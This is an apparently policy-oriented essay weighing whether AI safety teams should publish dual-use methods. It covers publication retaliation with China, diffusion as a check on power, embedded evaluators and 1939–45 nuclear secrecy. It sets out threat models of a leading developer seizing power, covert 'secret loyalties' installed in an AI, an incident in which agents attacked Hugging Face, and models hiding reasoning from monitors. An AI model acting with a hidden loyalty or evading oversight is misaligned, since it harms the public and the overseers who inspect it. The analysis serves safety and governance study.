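American restrictions on publishing would extend the American lead by less if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing in return. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year American papers speed up Chinese developers by three months and Chinese papers speed up American leaders by one month. After a year, the American lead would be three months longer if only the Americans stopped publishing, but two months longer if both countries did. In the second case, both countries would also reach dangerous capabilities later, which someone who weights every developer equally would welcome.

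Chinese companies would also lose what they learn from one another's papers. If that slowed them by another month, the American lead would again be three months longer. China would avoid this loss only if its companies could share methods at home without the methods leaking abroad.

Past behaviour suggests that Chinese companies publish for their own reasons, rather than in exchange for others' research. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, design and training method. DeepSeek and Moonshot later published detailed papers and weights anyway. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to further adoption, with more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026.

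Those reasons may not last. The House committees point out that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its best models. American companies could keep running the weights they already have but would miss later versions, and the American alternatives are currently weaker.

According to Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist quoted in *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, government limits on publishing would also drive a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere and slow American innovation. For methods that improve both safety and capability, the post suggests a narrower restriction, withholding only the details that help capability most. For the safety team, that could mean describing how to reward truthfulness while leaving out how to make the training cheap.

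One team's decision to withhold a paper is very unlikely to change what Chinese laboratories publish, so the team can ignore retaliation when deciding whether to publish. But a government considering a rule for all American laboratories should first estimate the loss of Chinese methods and models that retaliation could cause.

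## Counting diffusion as a check on concentrated power

People who want to keep AI research from Chinese developers often fear what a powerful state could do with it. The same fear can apply to whoever is in the lead, including an American company or the American government. This fear is a reason to see some good in helping followers, because a leader with close rivals is less able to dominate everyone else.

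Bostrom distinguishes two problems that advanced AI creates: getting AI to do what its designers intend (the control problem) and getting the people it empowers to use it for the common good (the political problem). He expects a narrower lead to make the control problem harder, but also to make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. He thought the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

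### How a long lead becomes power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI. Its account of how a single project would gain power also fits a company whose rivals have fallen far behind:

1. The leader attracts more money, staff and computing power, because customers and investors have nowhere better to go.
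2. It no longer needs to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so it can reserve them for itself.
3. Fewer outsiders have the expertise to notice misconduct, or a commercial reason to expose it.
4. The government comes to depend on one company, and the two become less independent of each other.
5. A few people can then use AI that nobody else can match to seize power or keep it.

Somebody inside the project could also give its AI a secret loyalty, a disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Forethought thinks such a loyalty would be easier to hide if no rival project employed experts who could find it. Past coups have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI that could do their jobs would make their refusal matter less.

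A leading AI developer could do harm without staging a coup. It could build its own interests into the advice its AI gives, and customers who noticed would have no equally good product to switch to. It could also charge more. In a simple textbook model where firms choose how much to sell, a monopolist sets its price halfway between its cost and the most any customer would pay. The price falls to a third of the way up from cost with two equal firms, a quarter with three, and a sixth with five. The first rival lowers prices the most, and each later one lowers them by less than the one before.

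A leading AI developer can unintentionally widen its lead by being careful. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes an Axios report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Holding those models back protects the public from misuse, but it also leaves the companies with AI that nobody else can buy.

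How much power a lead brings depends on how fast AI improves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a work-in-progress note, considers the possibility that AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. It also considers the possibility that bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. In that case, a lead of a few months would bring the leader little more than some extra profit.

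### Why race models treat the same lead as safe

A leader with no close rival can do more or less as it likes. In race models such as *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader uses that freedom to be careful, because a disaster would hurt it as well as everyone else. But it has no such reason to avoid dominating other people, which would benefit it. The models' disaster probabilities leave out this danger, because a race counts as safe if the winner's AI works as intended, even if the winner then rules everyone else.

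A rough comparison can include both dangers. Treating a catastrophic accident, disastrous misuse and a seizure of power as equally bad, a long lead is safer than a short one if:

accident risk avoided + misuse risk avoided > chance the leader would try to seize power × chance its lead would let it succeed

Suppose a long lead reduces accident risk by 4 percentage points because the leader has time for testing. It also leaves one group with the technology instead of three. If each group has a 1% chance of misusing it disastrously, having two fewer groups reduces risk by another 2 points, for a total of 6.

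| Leader | Chance it would try | Chance it would succeed | Added risk | Safer lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well governed, with a decisive lead | 5% | 50% | 2.5 points | Long |
| Badly governed, with a lead that is rarely decisive | 30% | 10% | 3 points | Long |
| Badly governed, with a decisive lead | 30% | 50% | 15 points | Short |

In this example, a short lead is safer only when the leader is badly governed and its lead is decisive. Even then, a long lead is safer if the technology would otherwise spread widely. With 20 groups instead of three, the chance that at least one misuses it disastrously is 18%, and a long lead avoids about 17 points of that risk.

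The number of groups matters most where attack is much easier than defence. Bostrom's example is a cheap engineered microbe that could devastate the natural environment and that nobody can afford to guard against. The more people who can make one, the more likely somebody is to release it, perhaps by accident. Where defenders can limit or repair the damage, widespread misuse is a smaller worry than permanent rule by a small group.

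A team can't measure these chances, but it can find out who can dismiss the leading developer's chief executive and whether any outsider can see how the company uses its strongest internal models.

### One project or several

Merging the Western AGI projects would affect all these risks, and Forethought finds most of the effects hard to predict.

| | One Western project | Several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Less, though teams inside the project may still race | More, though regulation could limit it and companies might compete on safety |
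| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could lengthen the lead, but China might speed up in response | A shorter lead, perhaps, but less provocation |
| Theft of model weights | Probably better protection, but more serious attacks | More systems to protect, though the government could help |
| Power | Much more concentrated | Spread across companies that compete with one another |

Forethought's best guess is that concentrating power in a single project would do more harm than good, but it warns against confidence either way. A merged project could have formal limits, such as a ban on political lobbying, but Forethought doubts they would hold once the project had enormous power. Competing companies must keep improving access to survive, whereas a single project would offer access only as long as its policy required it.

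This conclusion depends partly on Forethought's estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a dangerous concentration of power in return for even a modest reduction in racing.

Having more projects raises both the chance that at least one works out how to build AGI safely and the chance that at least one causes a disaster. If five projects each have an independent 20% chance of finding a safe method, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. The same calculation applies if each has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. These chances don't cancel out, because a safe method helps only if the other projects adopt it, while a disaster harms people whatever the other projects do.

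A published paper affects the number of competitors far less than a government decision to merge projects or keep them apart, but it can help another competitor survive. Suppose AI earns $30 billion a year in total and each project costs $10.5 billion a year. If the projects share the revenue equally, it can support two of them. A method that cuts the cost by 10%, as in the opening case, allows it to support three. This benefit disappears if the existing projects spend the savings on bigger models and the cost of competing rises again.

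### The charge that slowing down protects incumbents

Some critics think proposals to slow AI development are themselves a way of concentrating power. They accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defines this as a dominant company shaping regulation to protect incumbents rather than the public or competition.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's November plan for audits, resident evaluators and government power to block training. VandeHei and Allen quote his objection that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 3.3% for one with $600 million. Sacks also worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. If the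 law treated each one as a new model, a company that had adapted a dozen might pay for a dozen assessments.

In September, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop seeking an approval process for AI and an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Fudenberg and Koh cite two other critics, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Horowitz's firm, a16z, summarises his view in Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), *The Fight Over Open Source AI*. He considers open models essential for security, innovation and competition, and worries about a few companies dominating AI. As an investment firm, a16z may profit from the policies he favours. Doctorow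 makes his case in a book published in June 2026. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review by a longtime admirer, rejects his cynicism about the AI safety movement and the idea that AI risk is invented.

Amodei answered the general charge in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, citing California's SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also said the pacing Anthropic envisages would slow only the very best models and let others catch up, to the leaders' disadvantage.

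An exemption protects the smallest companies, but those just above the threshold would bear the heaviest burden for their size. They are also among the most likely future rivals, so a law meant to preserve competition should tighten its requirements gradually. Amodei is right that slowing only the leaders would narrow their lead, but the leaders might still gain if an agreement about speed also made them compete less on price and quality. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, concludes that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

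The same suspicion applies to a team that withholds a paper, because this protects its employer from competition, whatever reason the team gives. One test is whether the employer would share the method privately with a rival it considers equally careful. If it wouldn't, its motive is probably commercial.

### When followers don't limit the leader's power

The followers that can use a cheaper training method are mostly large companies and states. Helping them may turn a market with two powerful AI developers into one with three. Customers would probably pay less, but most people would have no more say than before in how anyone uses AI.

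Followers also need computing power, which matters more once everyone has the same algorithms. In that case, Bostrom expects the distribution of power after advanced AI to resemble the present one, because wealthier actors can get more computing power and governments can partly control it. This is an improvement only if one would rather leave AI to existing governments, elites and ordinary people, in proportion to their present power, than to whichever laboratory makes a breakthrough.

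Bostrom also describes how openness could help a small group take control. If powerful hardware is already plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small team could combine that idea with published research and overtake much larger teams. This seems less likely at present, because training compute explains most of the difference in performance among the best models. Amodei likewise argues that open weights shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He has a commercial reason to play down open models, but Bostrom made a similar point about shared algorithms years earlier.

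Rivals that copy from one another may also share flaws. Suppose three rivals each have a 40% chance of exposing or resisting an abuse of power by the leader. If their chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one succeeds. If all three built their models with a method whose hidden flaw makes them succeed or fail together, the chance is 40%. Even very different AI systems might fail to protect people from other AI systems. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them.

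A follower may limit only some kinds of power. A strong Chinese developer could stop an American company from dominating the world market, or make it harder for the American government to coerce other countries. But it could do little to stop an American president from using AI against opponents at home. American companies, courts and officials are better placed to prevent that, as long as the government can't order the companies to cooperate.

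### Checks that don't spread capability

Some limits on a leader's power don't require every developer to become more capable. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It also suggests requiring the leader to sell rival projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about ten months, so a rival able to buy and run the weights wouldn't need to be much more than ten months behind.

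The leader's closest rivals are already less than ten months behind, so the rule would change little unless one company pulled away. A published paper narrows the lead immediately, whether or not the lead is dangerous. The rule could also exclude careless buyers, who would be free to read a paper.

Outside inspection is another option. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluators with enough funding and access, and for a government able to block dangerous models. It also calls for developers to protect their systems against their own staff, which would make a secret loyalty harder to install. But a government that can veto every powerful model could abuse that power, and Anthropic warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

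Developers could also publish the code that defines an AI's objective while withholding the code that makes the AI good at achieving it, as Krakovna (2016) proposed in *Clopen AI*. Outsiders could then check whose values the AI serves, and rivals would gain little. The published code wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty added elsewhere, so inspectors would still need access to the finished model.

Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin reports that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software, so victims won't have to prove negligence. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is a weak defence against a seizure of power, because courts could award damages only if they remained independent afterwards.

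Several countries could instead control one project together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a project. Bostrom similarly notes that a single body able to settle the world's most serious disputes need not be controlled by a small group. A joint project would still need safeguards against a takeover by one member or by its own managers.

These checks would reduce the need for diffusion, but few of them exist. VandeHei and Allen point out that 11 weeks after Amodei's September call for oversight, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Companies had signed an accord at the White House, but it was voluntary and they could presumably leave it. Until stronger checks exist, uplift to an independent follower deserves some credit.

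### A credit for follower uplift

The credit belongs among the benefits in the sum for net harm. For each month of uplift to a follower:

credit = harm from a seizure of power × chance of one if no rival resists × chance the recipient would prevent it × chance all other rivals fail to × progress from one month

"Progress from one month" is how far a month of uplift takes the recipient towards being a capable rival. The table assumes that a month covers a tenth of the distance and that a seizure of power would do 1,000 units of harm, ten times as much as an unprotected frontier model in the earlier examples. The leader has a 10% chance of attempting a seizure and, without resistance, a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries, so the overall chance without resistance is 5%. Each of the other capable rivals has an independent 40% chance of preventing the seizure.

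| Recipient | Chance it would prevent a seizure | Credit with no other capable rival | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent closed follower | 40% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Independent open-weight follower | 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Follower that depends on the leader for computing power | 10% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Small group with too little computing power | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

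The open-weight follower gets a slightly higher chance because the leader can't cut off people who already have the follower's model. A developer gets little or no credit for further uplift if it is already a capable rival or if it would overtake the leader, since overtaking would only change who has the dangerous lead.

In the earlier examples, a month of uplift had a weight of 2.6 for the closed follower and 6.1 for the open-weight one. With three other capable rivals, the credits reduce these weights to 2.2 and 5.6. To cancel the closed follower's weight, the chance of a seizure of power would need to be about 30% instead of 5%. With no other capable rival, 6.5% would be enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already limit one another's power to some extent, so for now the credit should usually be small.

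An agreement among the leaders could change that. If two of the three other rivals joined the leader in a coordinated slowdown and stopped acting as checks on it, the credit for an independent closed follower would rise from 0.4 to 1.2. But uplift to that follower could also cut the slowdown short, so the team would have to enter both a larger benefit and a larger harm.

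## Counting the gains to academic and independent safety researchers

In the last calculation, small groups without much computing power earned no credit because they could never compete with a leading developer. Many academic and independent safety researchers are in this position, but they may still use a published method to make AI safer. What they gain from a paper should therefore count as a benefit.

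### What outsiders get

Published capability work gives outsiders methods they couldn't afford to develop themselves. For example, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took GRPO from DeepSeek's paper without paying for the experiments that produced it.

Open models give academic and independent safety researchers access to the weights, so they can read a model's internal activity, switch off a component, or retrain the model and see what changes. Customers of a closed model mostly see its answers.

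Open models also let outsiders check a company's claims without its permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluations from 2025. Six were partnerships with the developer. METR did the other three, all on models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family, without company involvement, so it could not have lost access over an unwelcome result. Other people can also repeat such tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

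### Safety findings that needed open models

In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's Olmo 3 model to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses marked as better and worse. The training made Olmo generally more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this harmful compliance to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers could then change those pairs and compare the retrained model with Ai2's official versions.

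Before full training, their method can also predict which behaviours a dataset will strengthen. It found that Olmo had become more likely to write stories in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish, a change that nobody would have tested for.

Goodfire needed more than Olmo's weights for this. It used the individual training examples, intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes, which many open-weight developers don't release. Ai2 has an interest in advertising its openness, but the main finding is a flaw in its own data.

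Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Other researchers had trained models to forget material about cyberattacks and released them. Shone and Dunlap compared these models' neurons with those of the originals to see how each method lowered test scores and whether the facts remained. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This gives a developer about to release model weights another reason to filter the training data rather than rely on unlearning.

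Goodfire's work on hallucinations is a third example, because it relied on Google's downloadable Gemma model.

Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a few neurons at any moment. These findings may not all apply to the most powerful models. The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether such techniques work on their unpublished designs, though at least some of them probably do.

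"Outside" researchers are also a mixed group. Shone and Dunlap's work came through an Anthropic fellowship, and Goodfire is a well-funded company. A university group might have the same models but lack the computing power to run the same experiments.

### The 2023 dispute over interpretability

In 2023, AI safety researchers argued online about whether to publish research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Both sides wanted AI to be safer but disagreed about whether publication would help capability researchers more than safety researchers.

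The first argument for publishing was that very few people worked on interpretability and a great many worked on capability, so a paper would speed up safety research by a far larger proportion than capability research. It might also draw in academics, who were going to publish something anyway and might otherwise publish capability work. Publishing also seemed unlikely to advance capability much, because most advances in AI had come from high-level insights and trial and error, and hardly any from understanding a particular network.

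The other side thought the record was good only because interpretability still didn't work well. One researcher's standard for real understanding was being able to write a program as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by hand. Anyone who could do that could presumably also build something better. On this view, understanding a system and improving it require the same knowledge, much as reactors and bombs rely on the same physics. Hyena, an alternative to the transformer, was already a possible example, because its designers drew on research into what transformers' components do.

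The argument from numbers is weaker than it looks because it depends on what kind of help a publication gives. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 people work on safety and 25,000 on capability.

| What the publication does | Gain to safety research | Gain to capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 50 researcher-years of work in each field | 1.2 months | Less than a day |
| Makes every researcher 2% more productive for a year | 0.24 months | 0.24 months |

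If a paper answers a question that each field would otherwise have had to work out once, the smaller field gains much more time. If it provides a tool that everyone uses, the comparison depends on whether the tool helps safety researchers more than it helps the others, not on the size of the field.

One of the best replies to the case for secrecy focused on tools. Its author compared interpretability to the car, which improved through thousands of small changes by people who used it and complained about it. If progress depends on one great insight, a small group can perhaps keep that insight private without losing much, but if it depends on a good software package, secrecy excludes most of the people who would improve the package. The author expected such tools to speed up capability too, but still preferred a world where AI was six months further along and anyone could look inside a model.

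If potential harm doubles every four months, as in the earlier examples, it nearly triples in six months, so the tools would have to prevent about 65% of the harm to offset that increase.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a middle way in which researchers from several organisations would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares didn't think the field was close to dangerous insights yet, and accepted that closing it would slow its growth. But if interpretability became good enough to matter, he expected it to produce serious capability gains before it made anyone safe, so researchers would have to stop publishing openly before those gains arrived. He also thought it much more important to stop the open publication of plain capability research.

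Others suggested deciding case by case, sharing risky papers first with a few trusted people and publishing the rest. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, thought deciding what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish, since work that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing. He also thought newcomers worried about this far too much.

Since then, interpretability has become useful for building models. In February 2026, Goodfire described a programme to guide a model's training by understanding what the model is learning, and gave its work on hallucinations as an early example. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s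 Eye*. They reportedly discussed a price of more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. A company might pay that much for better safety monitoring, better training or both, so the offer doesn't show what the research is mainly useful for.

Interpretability research is now also being used for safety. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains that Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to specific problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It now works on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of incidents, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. This work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes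 may reveal less.

The people who worried that the two uses would be hard to separate were therefore right, though neither use has yet required the complete understanding they had in mind. *Features as Rewards* used the same probes to detect false claims and to train the model, and calling a paper like that interpretability doesn't make it safe.

### Letting a few outsiders in

A developer that doesn't want to publish can let selected outsiders examine its work. This resembles Soares's network, with contracts in place of promises.

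Until recently, contracts tightly restricted what outside testers could disclose. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models and much non-public information, but again approved what METR could disclose.

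After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators would need to work inside the company with an employee's access.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR such access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research sets out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does so in *Announcing an Embedded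 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
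| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact set categories and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| What the assessor can reveal about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

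These terms are better than the old ones, since an assessor can at least tell the public what is missing. They still fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to staff and none can read the company's internal chat. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

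Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Embedded assessors can see things they could not learn from a paper or an open model, such as a training run in progress. They are probably better than publication for checking a leading company's claims. But there are only a handful of them, the company picks them, and nobody else can repeat their work. The public also has to take some of their conclusions on trust, as with METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic.

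Restricted access is a much poorer substitute for published methods. If the safety team shows its truthfulness method to an embedded assessor, the assessor can confirm that the company's models invent fewer facts, but no university group learns the method and no other company's models improve.

### Putting a number on the benefit

Outside research reduces risk only if developers use it, and nobody seems to have counted how often they do. Developers sometimes take advice they have asked for. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had outside experts review its attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible. The experts' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. This example is weaker evidence that developers use research they didn't ask for.

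The extra benefit of publishing openly, compared with sharing privately, is roughly:

extra benefit = months gained by outside safety research × harm a month of its results could prevent × share of that harm prevented in practice × share of the gain that private sharing can't provide

Suppose the team's paper would put outside safety research half a month ahead. A month's worth of results might prevent 20 units of harm if every developer used them, about as much harm as a month of progress adds to an unprotected frontier model in the earlier examples. Developers use enough of the research to prevent a fifth of that. A trusted network would include 30% of the researchers who could benefit, so private sharing would miss 70% of the gain. The extra benefit of publishing is 0.5 × 20 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 1.4 units.

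In the earlier example, the cheap training method caused about 1.6 units of harm through a closed follower and 3.6 through an open-weight one. The benefit to outside researchers would cancel the first harm if adoption rose from 20% to 23%, and the second if it rose to 51%. All of these inputs are guesses. Adoption is the one most worth investigating, and a team can do so by asking a few companies whether they used its last paper.

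When counting the gains to academic and independent safety researchers, a team should include only the further research they do with the method. The safety that companies gain by adopting the method directly is a separate benefit.

### If careful people stop publishing

A rule against helping careless developers would mostly bind careful researchers, because careless ones would ignore it. If careful researchers stop publishing, other people will write the papers students read and build the tools everyone uses.

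Suppose careful authors write 40 of the 100 influential AI papers that appear in a year. If they withhold half of theirs, their share falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80). Newcomers would find less safety work to build on and fewer people to work with, and might reasonably conclude that the field had little to offer them.

Something like this has already happened with models. Leading American companies keep their best weights private, while most Chinese laboratories release theirs. Outsiders who want a strong model whose internals they can examine therefore often study a Chinese one, and learn less about the models of the companies with the best safety scores. Some of those companies have good reasons to keep their weights private, given the risk of misuse, but doing so hinders outside safety research.

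The objection is much stronger against a general habit of not publishing than against withholding an occasional paper. If the careful authors hold back only the four papers most useful to careless developers, their share falls from 40% to 37.5%. They can still publish tests, failed experiments and methods that do little to advance capabilities.

For a single paper, the team should ask who would publish the method if it didn't. In the earlier estimate, a follower would take eight months to find the cheap training method alone. If that follower published only the cheap part, other developers would get the savings without the truthfulness. The team could reduce this risk by publishing only the truthfulness part now.

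## What nuclear history shows about sharing with less trusted states

A team that withholds a paper risks somebody else publishing the same thing. Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, when a few of them tried to keep uranium research from Nazi Germany. After the war, American officials argued over sharing nuclear knowledge with the Soviet Union, with countries that had no bomb, and eventually with Pakistan. They usually feared a recipient's intentions as well as its carelessness, so these disputes test a broad form of the weighting rule, in which help does more harm when it goes to a less trusted state.

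### The campaign to withhold fission research

According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, American-born physicists hardly thought of using their science for war. The first attempts to restrict publication came mainly from a small group of immigrants around Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee.

From 1933, Szilard worried about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct the campaign for secrecy. In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he then had in mind.

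In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms could split. By mid-March he, Enrico Fermi and colleagues at Columbia University had found that each split released about two neutrons, barely enough to make a chain reaction look possible. The physicists were finishing their papers as German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow a majority, and *Physical Review* held the papers back.

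Szilard's friends then cabled Paris, where Frédéric Joliot led the only other group doing this kind of experiment. They proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

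Joliot refused to join the pact. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everybody would keep an agreement that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. He might also struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power if others published first. Like Fermi, he thought a bomb was many years away, and he expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An inaccurate American press release had also given the impression that the main result was already public.

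On April 22, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to two government ministries, and official research began in Germany and Britain. Weart thinks the paper may also have helped start Soviet research.

The paper gave German scientists a reason to take the problem seriously, much as a product launch shows AI companies that something can work. It is much less clear how many months the paper saved them, because German chemists had already discovered fission and the Columbia group had a similar result that it probably would not have withheld for long on its own.

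Secrecy worked better the following year. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon in the spring of 1940 and found that it absorbed very few. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia work, sided with Szilard, and Fermi kept the result secret.

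German scientists later measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. By the earlier method for estimating uplift, the value of withholding the figure depended on how soon Germany would find it alone. A sensible guess in 1940 would have been a few months, but Germany didn't find it during the war. A team that estimates a rival's search time should therefore allow for the rival making a mistake that the paper would have corrected.

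The secrecy also misled allies. British scientists followed the lead of French colleagues who had escaped to England, and they too thought carbon was an unlikely choice for reactors.

Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear research secret are the best-known success of scientific secrecy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) estimates that they probably slowed the German project, but adds that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Nobody could have known that in 1940, though, and the harm that secrecy guarded against was enormous.

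Some physicists didn't recognise what their own work could be used for. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that contained, without Turner realising it, the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay it. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* published the first step of that route in a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had not connected their research with fission. An AI safety team can make the same mistake, so before publishing a method it should ask someone outside its specialism to look for other uses.

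By then Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, was setting up a committee to review American papers on fission, and journal editors agreed to send it the ones they received. The committee released harmless papers and sent sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The government took no part in the review. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, before the German advance through France.

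### Whether to share with the Soviet Union

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb project. Their note of the conversation is enclosed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The question arose again as the bomb neared completion.

In June 1945 seven Manhattan Project scientists, including Szilard, told the government in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. They pointed out that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They thought an international agreement was possible because every country had reason to fear nuclear war, but they also thought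 that bombing a Japanese city without warning might destroy the trust such an agreement required.

Franck and colleagues also argued that if no agreement was possible, the United States should delay showing that the bomb worked. They expected rivals who had to rely on guesswork to enter the race later and more reluctantly.

Within two months in 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson changed his mind about sharing with the Soviet Union. In July, he doubted in *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us* that any international body could control atomic energy if one of its leading members was a police state. He wanted to go slowly and see whether the US could use Soviet interest in the bomb to win political reform. By September 11, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) recommended approaching Moscow at once, without making reform a condition.

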